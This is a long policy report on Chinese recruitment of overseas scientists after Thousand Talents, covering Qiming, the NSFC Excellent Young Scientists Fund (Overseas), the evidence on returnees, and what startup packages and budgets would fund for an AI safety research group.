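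Recruitment continued under other names. NSFC took over awards for early-career scientists. For more senior people, the main replacement was Qiming ("Enlightenment"). Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) described the program, drawing on more than 500 government documents and interviews with people who knew it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees Qiming, whereas the Party's Organization Department ran Thousand Talents. Qiming covers scientific and technological fields, including sensitive or classified ones such as semiconductors. Winners typically receive a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan, compared with the 1 million yuan that the central government once paid each full-time Thousand Talents member.

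Local governments were paying more as well. In Zhejiang province, the city of Huzhou offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for nominating a successful Qiming candidate. Wenzhou was prepared to invest up to 200 million yuan in each recruit under the provincial Kunpeng Plan, including the personal reward, start-up funding and housing. One headhunter promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate.

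Recruiters posted openly about the Qiming program on LinkedIn and on ResearchGate, a social network for academics, and the Beijing Institute of Technology named a 2021 winner on its website. But the government did not publicise the winners, and Reuters could not determine how many people the program had recruited.

The government published lists up to 2017, which allowed Ash and colleagues to compare applicants, winners and people who took up their posts. Shi and colleagues also needed names to find the 73 people who had turned the award down. Studies of later cohorts have to rely on CVs and university web pages, where winners with a home in the United States or an American passport have good reason to omit the title. The winners who can still be found are likely to have few remaining ties to the United States, and their careers may differ from those of other winners.

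The alternative is to infer moves from the addresses on published papers. These addresses can show that someone left Michigan for Hangzhou, but not whether a talent program paid for the move. All the large studies of the years after 2018 use this method, so they measure the return of Chinese scientists in general. They can test the effect of American pressure on returns, but can't count the returns that a particular program produced.

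Keeping recruits' names secret also hurt the scientists it was meant to protect. A US university could once check a professor's name against a public list. Without one, it has to rely on the professor's word, and honest recruits can't easily show that they are telling the truth.

### Fewer people with one foot in each country

American pressure could reduce or increase recruitment to China. It could frighten people in US posts away from Chinese programs or cut the contacts through which Chinese universities find candidates, but it could also persuade others to leave the United States altogether.

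Reports describe a fear of joining a program while employed in the United States, but its extent is hard to measure. Two people familiar with Qiming told Reuters that Chinese scientists abroad, especially those with foreign citizenship or permanent residency, worried about US investigations and about losing international opportunities. In some cases, the two said, Chinese chip companies would offer such people roles in their overseas operations instead. Other semiconductor experts hesitated because of Chinese politics or because China lagged in their field. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang, reported more than 200 applicants for talent programs in 2022, but only eight successful candidates from the previous year had come back. These figures don't give a refusal rate, because they cover different groups of people and China's pandemic border controls were still in force.

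The largest survey, *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), collected answers from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. According to *Reverse Brain Drain*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had considered leaving the United States. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the people avoiding grants, 84% gave fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form as a reason.

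The survey may overstate fear because frightened people are more likely to respond, and nobody had asked the same questions before 2018, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. Among the reasons given for feeling unsafe, anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) were almost as common as government investigations (67%). The paper also cites a fall in applications to the National Science Foundation, of 28% among Asian Americans and 17% overall, but that comparison runs from 2011 to 2020 and so includes seven years before the China Initiative began.

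The answers are still informative about AI, because engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful and the most likely to avoid federal grants. A scientist with those fears would be unwise to take a part-time Chinese post, but a full-time move carries much less legal risk. Yanbo Wang, who studied Young Thousand Talents, told Axios that the program's full-time requirement reduced concerns about conflicts of interest and intellectual property. American pressure therefore fell hardest on part-time posts, and anyone still tempted by an offer had more reason to either refuse it or resign and move to China. If Hannas and colleagues are right that part-time members served China well, American investigators closed off an arrangement that was useful to China, even when they pushed a scientist to move there.

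### What happened to joint research

Jia and colleagues give the best causal evidence on the effects of American pressure, although it concerns research output more than recruitment. They compared two groups of medical and life scientists in the United States who led their own research. The first group, of 35,140 people, had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second, of 78,086, had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but with no one in China up to 2018. If the NIH inquiries harmed research, the first group's output should have fallen relative to the second's once the inquiries began.

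The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, compares how much citations fell in each group. They fell in both after 2018 because recent papers have had less time to be cited. On a logarithmic scale, total citations fell by 0.96 in the group with Chinese ties and by 0.87 in the other. The gap of 0.09, or about 9%, is a first estimate of the harm. Adjusting for earlier productivity and for whether a scientist was Asian raises the estimate to 10.5%. The number of papers in medicine and the life sciences fell by only about 2%.

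The two groups had moved in parallel until 2018 and began to diverge in 2019, before the pandemic. The losses were also larger in fields with more US–China collaboration and in fields more dependent on NIH, as one would expect if the inquiries were responsible. Citations may have fallen because the papers were worse or because other scientists had become reluctant to cite them, and there is no way to tell which from the study. Universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than the rest, so the damage evidently spread well beyond the people NIH named.

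Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the investigations affected researchers. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Most of the others had never been investigated but avoided new projects with China because any reporting mistake might lead to an investigation. Several had found good doctoral students and postdocs through their Chinese partners.

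These contacts also matter to Chinese recruiters. The prominent returnees whom Hannas and colleagues studied had dealt with Chinese institutions for years before moving, and a professor who stops visiting Hangzhou is less likely to hear about a post there. Lost collaboration may therefore slowly reduce recruitment, even as fear drives some researchers out of the United States. It is doubtful how far the result applies to AI, because computer scientists depend little on NIH and many AI researchers work at companies. But both groups face the same suspicion when they write papers with colleagues in China.

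### Did returns rise faster than before?

Xie and colleagues also tracked departures by searching a database of more than 200 million papers for scientists with Chinese surnames whose first publications had American addresses and whose later ones had foreign addresses. They found 19,955 between 2010 and 2021. Over that period, the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, or from about 430 people a year to about 1,750.

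Moves to other countries nearly doubled over the same period, from about 470 to 870. Fear of American investigators should have pushed people towards Canada and Singapore as well as China, so the fourfold rise in moves to China probably owes much to what Chinese institutions offered. Xie and colleagues accept that better funding and higher status drew people home, but they think the China Initiative also helped push them out.

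The figure most often quoted in support of that push is 75%. According to the Stanford centre's summary, departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began, which sounds like a sudden jump. The paper's supplement, as quoted by Chemistry World, refers to a departure rate "75% higher" in the last three years, but the quoted sentence gives no baseline. If the comparison is with the average of the nine earlier years, a steady trend would produce almost the same number. A curve that rises smoothly from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with no break in 2018, grows by about 10% a year, and its last three years average 74% more than the nine before them.

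Returns had already been growing at about that pace. Physics World reported that more than 4,500 Chinese researchers left the United States for China in 2017, roughly double the number in 2010, which is also growth of about 10% a year. That count is much larger than the one by Xie and colleagues because it covers people who had first published in China before going abroad, whereas theirs covers people who had started publishing in the United States.

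A better test uses the yearly figures. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), the preprint of the Xie study, has different totals from the final paper but gives moves from the United States to China for each year, with 1,490 in 2021. Extending the 2010 to 2018 figures in a straight line predicts about 1,280 moves for 2021, while extending them at a constant rate of growth predicts about 1,600. Returns in 2021 were therefore about 200 above the earlier trend if it was linear, or about 100 below it if it was exponential.

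Neither forecast accounts for the pandemic, which closed borders and delayed moves but may also have made people want to be near their parents. The counts also aren't adjusted for growth in the number of Chinese scientists in the United States, which would raise departures even if each person were no more likely to leave. Publication lag makes the timing of moves harder to determine, since a paper with a new Chinese address in 2019 may come from someone who accepted the job before the China Initiative began.

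Jia and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing two groups over the same years. They found that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States after 2018, relative to the other group. They call this evidence only suggestive, and few people in either group moved. Scientists with Chinese ties are also obvious candidates for better offers from China, so a rise in Chinese recruitment after 2018 could have produced the same result without any pressure from the US government.

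The longest series of returnee counts comes from a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang and colleagues, which covers 1.2 million scholars who published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises the paper. Ru, Tang and colleagues define a returnee as "an ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China", whether or not the person had a talent program award. By that definition, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees over the whole period came from the United States.

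This 45-fold rise overstates the increase in returns, because the method detects a return only when a scientist publishes in one of the selected journals from a Chinese address. The share of papers in those journals with an author based in China rose from about 4% in 2003 to 27% in 2022, so a scientist who returned in 2022 was much more likely to be counted than a similar one who returned in 2004. The comparison also uses only two end points, 18 years apart, so it can't show whether anything changed in 2018.

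Ru and colleagues do show that the returnees were getting stronger. Between 2003 and 2022, better-cited Chinese scientists in the United States became about 3 percentage points more likely to return relative to less-cited ones. Nearly all of that change came from chemistry. Returning chemists later outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs. The life sciences had the most departures in the Xie data, over 1,000 in 2021, and were the field where NIH had the most influence. Some of the scientists under the greatest pressure to leave may therefore have moved to places where their work suffered.

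Most Chinese scientists still stayed in the United States. In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten Chinese nationals with American science or engineering doctorates were in the country five years after graduating, and for recent graduates the figure was still about 83% in 2023. In the Xie survey, 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, and they must have included many who had thought about leaving. The pressure was clearly decisive for some individuals. Xi told Chemistry World that he had met researchers in China who lost their American jobs after prosecution and now have productive careers there. But the counts up to 2021 show little sign that such cases greatly changed the overall flow.

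The evidence is even thinner for AI. Ru and colleagues chose journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. In the Xie data, the life sciences, mathematics and physical sciences account for about 1,900 of the 2,621 departures in 2021, leaving about 700 for all other fields combined, including computer science. Zhu Songchun, a prominent AI researcher, did return in this period, leaving the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a Chinese consortium working on artificial general intelligence. The timing is consistent with the theory that American scrutiny drove researchers out, but it is equally consistent with Zhu returning because Beijing made him a very good offer.

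## 2021 onwards: the national fund for young scientists abroad

NSFC opened the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), also called the Overseas Young Scientists Fund, in 2021, after Young Thousand Talents had disappeared from public view. Early-career researchers abroad need a special fund because NSFC's ordinary grants are mostly closed to them. Under NSFC's general rules for 2026, a scientist abroad who has no job with a Chinese host cannot apply as an unaffiliated researcher.

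The fund's grant of 1 to 3 million yuan was worth about $140,000 to $418,000 at the exchange rate used in The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents as Trump cuts U.S* (2025). NSFC's guide does not mention a personal payment like the 500,000 yuan that Young Thousand Talents winners received, so a winner's income depends on the host and the local government.

### Who can apply

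Applicants in 2026 needed a doctorate and a birth date on or after 1 January 1986, so nobody over 40 qualified. NSFC moves the date forward by a year in each annual guide. The 2026 guide also calls for at least 36 consecutive months in a formal teaching or research post abroad between the doctorate and 15 June 2026. The employer should be a well-known university, research institute or company research department.

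NSFC can relax the 36-month requirement for someone with outstanding results, but only if their doctorate is from abroad and not from a joint program between a Chinese and a foreign university. A researcher with a Berkeley doctorate who has spent 30 months on the safety team of an American AI company can ask for an exemption. A colleague with the same experience but a Tsinghua doctorate has to wait six months and apply in a later round.

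Many Western safety researchers work at small nonprofits, which the guide does not mention. Such a nonprofit would presumably have to qualify as a well-known research institute, and a reviewer in Beijing may never have heard of it.

An applicant can hold a paid job in China while working abroad, but the time spent in that job does not count towards the 36 months. NSFC (2025) added this rule, along with the requirement for a "well-known" employer and the exclusion of joint programs from the exemption. None of the three appears in the 2024 conditions, as given in Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *关于申报2024年度国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目的通知* (2024). NSFC has therefore made the fund harder to qualify for if applicants split their work or study between China and another country, while trying to attract more applicants overall.

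People who moved to China on or after 1 January 2025 could still apply in 2026. A university can therefore hire someone first and nominate them more than a year later. This makes the fund's effect harder to judge. A winner who was already working in Hangzhou did not come back because of the award, although the prospect of applying may have been part of the job offer.

The fund is also open to foreigners with no Chinese ancestry. NSFC runs another fund only for foreign nationals. It pays 200,000 to 800,000 yuan a year, depending on seniority, for one or two years.

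### From nomination to arrival

In 2026 the online form opened on 10 April, and hosts had to submit applications by 15 June. Universities start recruiting before NSFC publishes its rules, so their early advertisements rely on the previous year's rules. For example, China CDC's *Invitation to Apply for the 2026 National Natural Science Foundation of China* asked for CVs by 13 March and counted work abroad only up to 15 April. A candidate who completed 36 months of work abroad in May would have looked ineligible under that notice but qualified under the final guide.

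The candidate attaches identity documents, the doctoral certificate, proof of foreign employment and the contract or letter of intent with the host. On the 2025 application form, the host must explain why it recommends the candidate, what it already has in the field and what support it will provide. It must also report what it has found about intellectual property disputes, non-compete clauses, confidentiality agreements and paid outside work. This check could be awkward for someone leaving an AI company, who may know how an unreleased model was trained and have promised not to discuss it.

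Applications then go through two rounds of review, according to The East is Read. At NSFC, specialists normally assess each application in writing first, and a panel then compares the strongest. Applicants and their friends sometimes contact reviewers privately to ask for favourable treatment. Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* (2026) describes this as a stubborn problem that NSFC has promised to keep fighting across its grants. If NSFC succeeds, that should help candidates who have spent their careers abroad and know few panel members.

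Communication University of China, a media university in Beijing, may still give priority in hiring to candidates who reach the final evaluation and fail. Under the 2026 guide, each person can apply to only one national talent program of this kind a year, so an unsuccessful candidate can't try another until the next year.

Winners resign from their foreign job only after NSFC announces the award, but the guide sets no calendar date for resigning or arriving and no penalty for staying abroad. NSFC pays the grant through the host, so a winner who never arrives presumably forfeits it. NSFC is stricter with one of its larger grants, described below, which it terminates if a winner from abroad has not started work by the end of November. About one in seven winners of Young Thousand Talents did not take up the post, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the new fund.

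### What a reviewer can reward in an AI safety candidate

The form offers ten specialisms: mathematics, physics, chemistry, environmental and earth sciences, information science, engineering, materials, life sciences, medicine and management science. An alignment researcher who trains and tests language models would almost certainly choose information science, while one who proves theorems about learning algorithms might choose mathematics. Someone who studies AI regulation would have to choose management science, and would fit awkwardly in a fund aimed mainly at the natural sciences and engineering. A philosopher working on alignment has no obvious category. The form does not list interdisciplinary research, although NSFC has a department for it.

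An applicant's choice of specialism matters because reviewers look for results that others in the field recognise. The form allows about 4,000 Chinese characters for past achievements and another 4,000 for planned research in China. Applicants can list five papers or books from the past five years, ten others, and up to ten further results such as patents and invited talks. They must name every author in the original order and explain their own contribution.

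These rules favour someone with five first-author papers on tricking chatbots into ignoring their safety training over a company researcher whose best work is internal or part of a report with a hundred authors. Research on attacks and defences also has an advantage because computer security specialists can judge it. A Chinese panel may have fewer members qualified to assess a paper on whether models deceive their developers.

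Reducing the risk from AI is not a criterion in itself. A sympathetic reviewer could count it towards the "scientific value" that applicants must explain, but another could just as easily treat an alignment paper as ordinary machine learning and score it on technical novelty. NSFC is piloting a separate scheme for "non-consensus" projects, which are highly original proposals on which reviewers disagree. An unusual alignment proposal might do better there, though the scheme is not aimed at recruits from abroad.

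The host institution chooses candidates according to its own preferences before any reviewer sees them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Overseas Outstanding Youth Program* (2025), a call from its school of automation, includes AI among 12 fields but gives priority to deep-sea exploration and avionics. Communication University of China asks for computer scientists and specialists in cyberspace security, which would suit a safety researcher who works on attacks.

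About half the main proposal concerns future work, so a candidate could openly propose an alignment agenda. They could also propose something more conventional and move to alignment later, because winners choose their own research direction. NSFC does not publish the applications, which would be good evidence of whether returnees brought their agendas with them, since each contains a dated plan from around the time of the move.

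### No public count of applicants or winners

NSFC does not publish how many people apply to the fund or win grants from it, so its selection rate is unknown. Young Thousand Talents selected between 15% and 30% of applicants in the years with published figures, but those rates are a poor guide to this fund, which has different rules and a different pool of candidates. In August 2026 NSFC announced more than 69,560 grants across its programs. *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (Jin) reports large increases in NSFC's standard grants and its grants for beginners but gives no figure for the overseas fund.

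The number of awards is also hard to estimate from NSFC's accounts. *国家自然科学基金委员会2025年度部门决算* (2026) reports that NSFC spent 3.448 billion yuan in 2025 under a heading for high-level scientific talent and 1.97 billion under another that includes "special talent projects". At 2 million yuan per award, the first sum would pay for about 1,700 awards and the two together for about 2,700. For comparison, Young Thousand Talents selected 1,228 people in 2017. But NSFC doesn't explain what else these headings cover or which of them includes the fund, so the true number could be a few hundred.

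The budget under the first heading has hardly changed. NSFC budgeted 3.2 billion yuan for 2022 (NSFC, 2022) and 3.1 billion for 2025. Spending in 2025 exceeded the budget because NSFC also used money left over from earlier years. If the overseas fund falls under that heading, it has probably not grown dramatically.

In 2025, however, NSFC held two rounds. It opened the usual one in February and on 30 July announced another to attract "more" young scientists from overseas. Peking University and several other universities advertised for candidates almost at once. The East is Read connects the timing with cuts to American science budgets, but the announcement does not mention the United States, and NSFC did not disclose how much money it had added. Under the rules in Shanghai Municipal Government's *SUTCM invites global talent to join new round of 2025 Excellent Young* (2025), applicants who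 had been ineligible in the spring because of timing could apply again, but others could not.

Universities sometimes publish their own figures. Shanghai Jiao Tong's school of automation, for example, reports 183 full-time faculty, including six recent winners of the overseas fund. A few such examples can't be added up to a national total, because universities with no winners have no reason to advertise it. An assessment included in NSFC's accounts found that its talent grants were concentrated in a few regions and institutions, so one successful school in Shanghai is unlikely to be typical.

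NSFC apparently thinks recruitment could work better. In July 2026 it invited proposals for about nine policy studies, each receiving roughly 300,000 yuan and running until the end of 2028. One of the topics is the institutional obstacles to bringing in high-level scientists from abroad.

### A similar grant from a different sponsor

For most applicants, the fund's terms are close to those of Young Thousand Talents.

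| | Young Thousand Talents | Overseas Young Scientists Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | The Party's Organization Department | NSFC |
| Maximum age | 40 | 40 |
| Experience abroad | Three years | 36 consecutive months after the doctorate |
| Work in China | Full-time | Full-time for at least three years |
| Research grant | 1 to 3 million yuan | 1 to 3 million yuan over three years |
| Personal payment from the central government | 500,000 yuan | None in the guide |
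| Names of winners | Public until 2017 | No public list |

The sponsor has changed from a Party department to a science foundation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). Recruitment is also more open than it was under the 2018 gag order. The Shanghai Astronomical Observatory, for example, now refers candidates to NSFC's public website.

Young Thousand Talents already had the new fund's full-time rule. The scientists who held two jobs did so under the senior branch of the Thousand Talents Plan, which the new fund does not replace. Yet The East is Read presents the rule as an answer to observers who suspect scientists of holding two jobs and passing American research to China.

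The change of sponsor makes little legal difference for an applicant in the United States. The risky period is still the time between signing a contract or letter of intent with a Chinese university and resigning from the American job. In 2026 that period could have begun in April or earlier and lasted until after the results were released.

If a professor in Michigan signs such an agreement in May and applies for an American federal grant in July, the application for up to 3 million yuan from the Chinese government is, on a plain reading, pending support. Leaving it off the American form could be a crime. The defence that won Franklin Tao's appeal would not help, since the agency would still be deciding on the grant. NSFC's guide does not ask applicants to tell their foreign employer that they have applied, so they alone are responsible for disclosing it.

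A researcher at an AI company may not have a federal grant, and so may not have to fill in such a form. The legal risk then comes mostly from the employment contract and trade secret law, and is much the same whichever Chinese body pays.

Applicants can't safely treat the award as an ordinary science grant either. US law restricts talent programs based on their terms and sponsors, not their names, and NSFC's own guide places the fund under the coordination rules for national talent programs. The new sponsor mainly makes the program look more like normal research funding. That may still affect recruitment, because a nervous postdoc who ignored an advertisement from a Party department might answer one from a science foundation.

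### What a winner can apply for next

NSFC now calls its three main awards for young scientists in China Categories A, B and C. According to HKU, Category C pays 300,000 yuan and is usually a researcher's first grant. Category B, formerly the Excellent Young Scientists Fund, pays 2 million. Category A, formerly the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars, pays 4 million, or 2.8 million in mathematics and management science.

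The overseas fund is the counterpart of Category B for people coming from abroad. The first guide, from 2021, applied the same limits to both. Anyone who held the domestic award, or was applying for it that year, could not apply for the overseas one. An overseas winner's next step is therefore Category A, where competitors include scientists who have spent years building groups in China.

Some researchers can now apply for Category A without first winning the overseas fund. NSFC's policy changes for 2026 created a separate review for men under 35 and women under 38, with long-term support for the winners. The rules allowed applicants to still be working abroad if they had signed an agreement with a host, but required them to start at the host by the end of November 2026 or lose the grant. A 33-year-old AI researcher with an exceptional record might prefer this to the overseas fund's award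 of at most 3 million yuan.

The few researchers who keep succeeding can receive much more money. Dannie Peng of the South China Morning Post reported that NSFC would assess Distinguished Young Scholars at the end of their grants and let the top 20% compete for another five years of funding. Someone who won every extension could receive up to 28 million yuan over 15 years. That would remove most of the pressure to follow other funders' priorities for a returnee who wants to spend a career on alignment. But one panel would first have to rank the returnee's work near the top of its field, and another would have to rank it above that of most earlier winners.

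The education ministry's Changjiang awards are a parallel route, offering professorial titles tied to a university post, with a junior version for younger scholars. The limit of one national award at each rank generally also applies across these programs, so a winner of the overseas fund would normally aim for the senior Changjiang title.

Most winners will also need NSFC's standard grant, the General Program. In information science, the most likely field for an AI safety researcher, NSFC funded 2,476 of 21,284 applications in 2025, or about 12%. The average grant was 500,000 yuan for four years' work, half the smallest award from the overseas fund.

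## What a startup package contains and what it buys an AI safety lab

A winner of the overseas fund still needs a salary, a home, students and computers. The host university provides most of these, and local governments may add money. Most of the offers below are open to scientists in any field or to AI researchers in general, so we have to work out what they would buy an AI safety group.

Much of a package depends on winning the award. SUSTech, a research university in Shenzhen, bases research funding partly on the outcome of the application. It reports that 38.67% of its candidates won in the first round of 2025, its best result so far. Tongji University's SRIAS reports a success rate above 60%. Even at these hosts, which advertise their success rates, a candidate has a good chance of missing the main part of the offer. Anhui University, in the inland city of Hefei, reduces the risk by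 promising a post on the state payroll to anyone who reaches the final review of a national program but is not selected.

### Salary, settling-in money and housing

Fudan University in Shanghai made one of the offers closest to AI safety. Its Institute of Trustworthy Embodied Artificial Intelligence, which opened in January 2025, works on systems that learn from the physical world and adhere to human values. It was recruiting at every level from postdoc to tenured professor, at salaries from 600,000 yuan to more than 1 million a year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Fudan University moves to recruit global AI research talent* (2025). Eligible young scholars from overseas could also receive 500,000 yuan tax-free for living costs and up to 900,000 towards buying a home. A new assistant professor would be safer budgeting for the lower salary and may not receive the full housing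 amount.

Less famous universities can pay as much or more. Anhui offers winners of the national award a salary of 1 million yuan and a settling-in allowance of 2 million. Nanchang University's *Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) Program* offers 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year, plus either a housing subsidy of 1 to 1.8 million yuan or a discount on a flat near campus. Southwest Jiaotong University pays at least 600,000 yuan a year and more than 1 million for settling in, according to Xinhua's *Going home, young sci-tech returnees plug into China's innovation drive* (2026). Tsinghua University publishes no figures for its College of AI, and Nanjing University (2026) negotiates each salary in its AI school. Both can probably rely on their reputations to attract applicants.

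Anhui's salary and allowance come to 5 million yuan over three years. A candidate who won the smallest national award would have 3 million yuan for research over the same period, including the university's match. A large total can therefore combine high personal pay with modest research funding, so candidates have to separate the two before comparing offers.

NSFC's guide mentions no personal payment, but Beijing Normal University promises winners a "national one-time subsidy" plus subsidies from Guangdong province and the city of Zhuhai.

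Housing varies more than salary. Guangxi University's *Application for the 2026 Overseas Outstanding Youth Program* offers a campus flat of about 110 square metres on a lease, which is useful on arrival but doesn't give the professor ownership. Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, lets its junior professors rent a flat or apply to buy a home in shared ownership. SUSTech provides either housing or a subsidy, depending on what is available.

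Most hosts also help with children's schooling, and some find work for spouses. Guangxi may put a spouse on the state payroll if the spouse has a doctorate or qualifies for a transfer, and it hires other spouses on outside contracts. For a working couple with a school-age child, these terms may matter more than another 100,000 yuan a year.

### Laboratory money

SRIAS advertises 2 to 6 million yuan for research, made up of the national award of 1 to 3 million and an equal amount from the university. An alignment researcher who proves theorems and needs little computing power could manage at the lower end. The Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, might suit such a person, because it lists the mathematical theory of AI among the fields in which it recruits through the fund.

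Anhui's figure of "up to CNY 9 million" applies only to a candidate who receives the maximum national award of 3 million, because the university adds two yuan for each yuan of national money. A candidate awarded 1 million would receive 3 million in total. The university promises only this ratio, and NSFC's reviewers decide the size of the national award.

Other AI departments do not state amounts. *Faculty Positions in Artificial Intelligence at ShanghaiTech University* (Tu, 2026) advertises "very generous" startup funding, with special incentives under an AI initiative that the university began in early 2026. Zhejiang University sets startup funding by discipline. This could help a group that needs GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, if the university counts the group as experimental.

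| Host | Personal money | Research money | Students and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, trustworthy AI institute | 600,000 to over 1 million a year; 500,000 living subsidy; up to 900,000 for a home | Startup grant, no sum | No numbers |
| Anhui University | 1 million a year; 2 million for settling in | 3 to 9 million, including the national award | 1 or 2 doctoral places a year; 2 or 3 staff |
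| Nanchang University | 500,000 to 800,000 a year; 1 to 1.8 million for housing, or a discounted flat | National award plus an unstated sum | 1 doctoral place and 2 or 3 master's places a year; 1 or 2 staff |
| SRIAS | No sum | 2 to 6 million, including the national award | Guaranteed yearly places, no number |
| Tsinghua University, College of AI | No sum | No sum | 2 university-funded doctoral places a year |

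### Students, postdocs and computing

Chinese universities limit how many doctoral students a professor can take on, even when the professor has money for more. Tsinghua offers two places a year and pays for them, which would give a professor six students by the third year. Nanchang offers one a year, which would give three. Dalian University of Technology offers four places spread over the first three years.

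A guarantee of doctoral places is worth more to junior professors than to senior ones, but junior professors are less likely to get one. Zhejiang University guarantees its most senior recruits doctoral places every year. For young professors in its "Hundred Talents" posts, the university and the college decide together how many places to provide. An alignment researcher would be competing for those places with colleagues whose subjects the college already knows. Anhui avoids this competition by giving its recruits one or two places a year that don't count toward the limits for their school and discipline.

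Postdocs are easier to promise because permission to hire costs the university nothing. Shenzhen University gives its distinguished professors one faculty position, one full-time research fellow and an unlimited quota of postdocs. SUSTech pays part of the cost of postdocs within a fixed quota and lets professors hire more with their own funds. Dalian's nine staff positions are for one associate professor, two assistant professors and six postdocs. Its offer is unusually large, but a professor who filled every post in the first year would spend most of that year managing people.

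Computing is often the vaguest item in a startup package, but an alignment group that trains and tests language models may need it most. SRIAS has a GPU computing centre, Tsinghua promises "robust compute" and ShanghaiTech offers access to high-performance computing, but none says how many GPUs a new professor can use or for how long. Without a reserved share, an alignment group may have to queue behind larger groups that train robots.

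### What provinces, cities and districts add

Shanghai's Pujiang grant pays 300,000 yuan, about $44,150, from December 2026 to November 2028, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Applications open for the 2026 Shanghai Magnolia Talent Program Pujiang Project* (2026). The program has four categories, including Category A for scientists at universities and institutes, Category B for people who work at or found companies, and Category D for urgently needed specialists in fields that include AI in 2026.

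The grant's category affects how the recipient can spend it. Under the Pujiang rules, the city pays the employer, and a Category D recipient may take up to 30% of the grant, or 90,000 yuan, as a living allowance. Category A grants follow the city's ordinary rules for science projects. An AI professor could therefore prefer Category D, but would need a recommendation from a suitable organisation and might compete with company founders.

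Most winners of the overseas fund can't add the Pujiang grant afterwards, because Shanghai excludes anyone who has received money from a national or Shanghai talent program since returning to China. NYU Shanghai's *2026 Pujiang Talents Program* (2026) interprets the exclusion more broadly, as covering any funding from the Shanghai or central government. The Pujiang rules don't forbid the opposite order, so a researcher could in principle move to Shanghai on a Pujiang grant and win the national award the following year. The rules are less clear about someone still abroad who applied for both in summer 2026 and won both, since that person would have received nothing "since returning" when the applications closed.

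Guangdong, in the south, adds local money to national awards more freely. Distinguished professors at Shenzhen University can receive national, provincial and city research money along with startup funds from the university, though its advertisement gives no amounts. Eligible professors also pay a lower income tax rate in the Greater Bay Area, the cluster of cities around Hong Kong that includes Shenzhen. CUHK-Shenzhen, a campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, mentions the lower rate in its call for AI faculty.

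One provincial scheme in Zhejiang would help a returnee's postdocs more than the returnee. The province's human resources department pays 50,000, 80,000 or 150,000 yuan for a postdoc's project and gives priority to AI in 2026. It lists computing, large models, robots and brain-inspired AI as examples but doesn't mention safety. The postdoc must have started within the past 18 months. The department also favours postdocs at companies and those in the province's mountain and island counties, so a university group in Hangzhou wouldn't benefit from either preference.

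Shanghai's districts also have their own schemes. Xuhui has a track for basic research at universities and hospitals, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Xuhui starts 2026 talent plan selection* (2026). It excludes people who hold a national or provincial title and have already received district money, so a national winner can apply once. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Hongkou launches funding for elite and young international talent* (2026) describes a one-time payment of 50,000 yuan before tax for young scientists who work for an employer in Hongkou and have a doctorate from a leading foreign university. The doctorate must date from 2023 or later, while NSFC normally requires 36 months of work abroad after the doctorate. Only someone who graduated in the first half of 2023 could have met both conditions in 2026 without an exemption.

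Xinhua reports that returnees in Sichuan can get up to 300,000 yuan in "startup funding", but the money may well be for founding a company rather than setting up a lab, since the article is mostly about entrepreneurs.

### A three-year budget

Suppose an AI safety researcher wins a national award of 2 million yuan and joins a Shanghai university that matches it one to one. The group then has 4 million yuan, about $590,000. If the researcher also wins the Pujiang grant, the total is 4.3 million yuan, about $630,000.

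The costs below are assumptions, since salaries vary widely between cities. The group employs one postdoc at 350,000 yuan a year and one engineer at 300,000. It has two doctoral students in its first year, three in the second and four in the third. The university pays their basic stipends, and the professor adds 50,000 yuan per student each year. Staff and student supplements together cost 2.4 million yuan over three years. Travel, workstations, data and commercial model fees cost another 400,000. The university pays the professor's salary, and the calculation ignores overheads.

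| National award | With 1:1 match | With Pujiang as well | Left for computing without Pujiang | Left for computing with Pujiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million ($290,000) | 2.3 million ($340,000) | 800,000 short | 500,000 short |
| 2 million | 4 million ($590,000) | 4.3 million ($630,000) | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 million | 6 million ($880,000) | 6.3 million ($930,000) | 3.2 million | 3.5 million |

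With the smallest award, the professor can't afford this group. Not hiring the engineer saves 900,000 yuan but leaves only 100,000 for computing if there is no Pujiang grant. The size of the national award matters far more than the city's contribution, because the match doubles the national award. A two-for-one match like Anhui's would turn the middle award into 6 million yuan, as much as the largest award brings in Shanghai.

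GPU rental prices change quickly, so this estimate assumes 20 yuan (about $3) an hour for one high-end GPU. At that price, 1.2 million yuan buys 60,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server continuously for about ten months. The Pujiang grant would add two and a half months. With the largest national award, the server could run for more than two years. At 10 yuan an hour, all these times would double.

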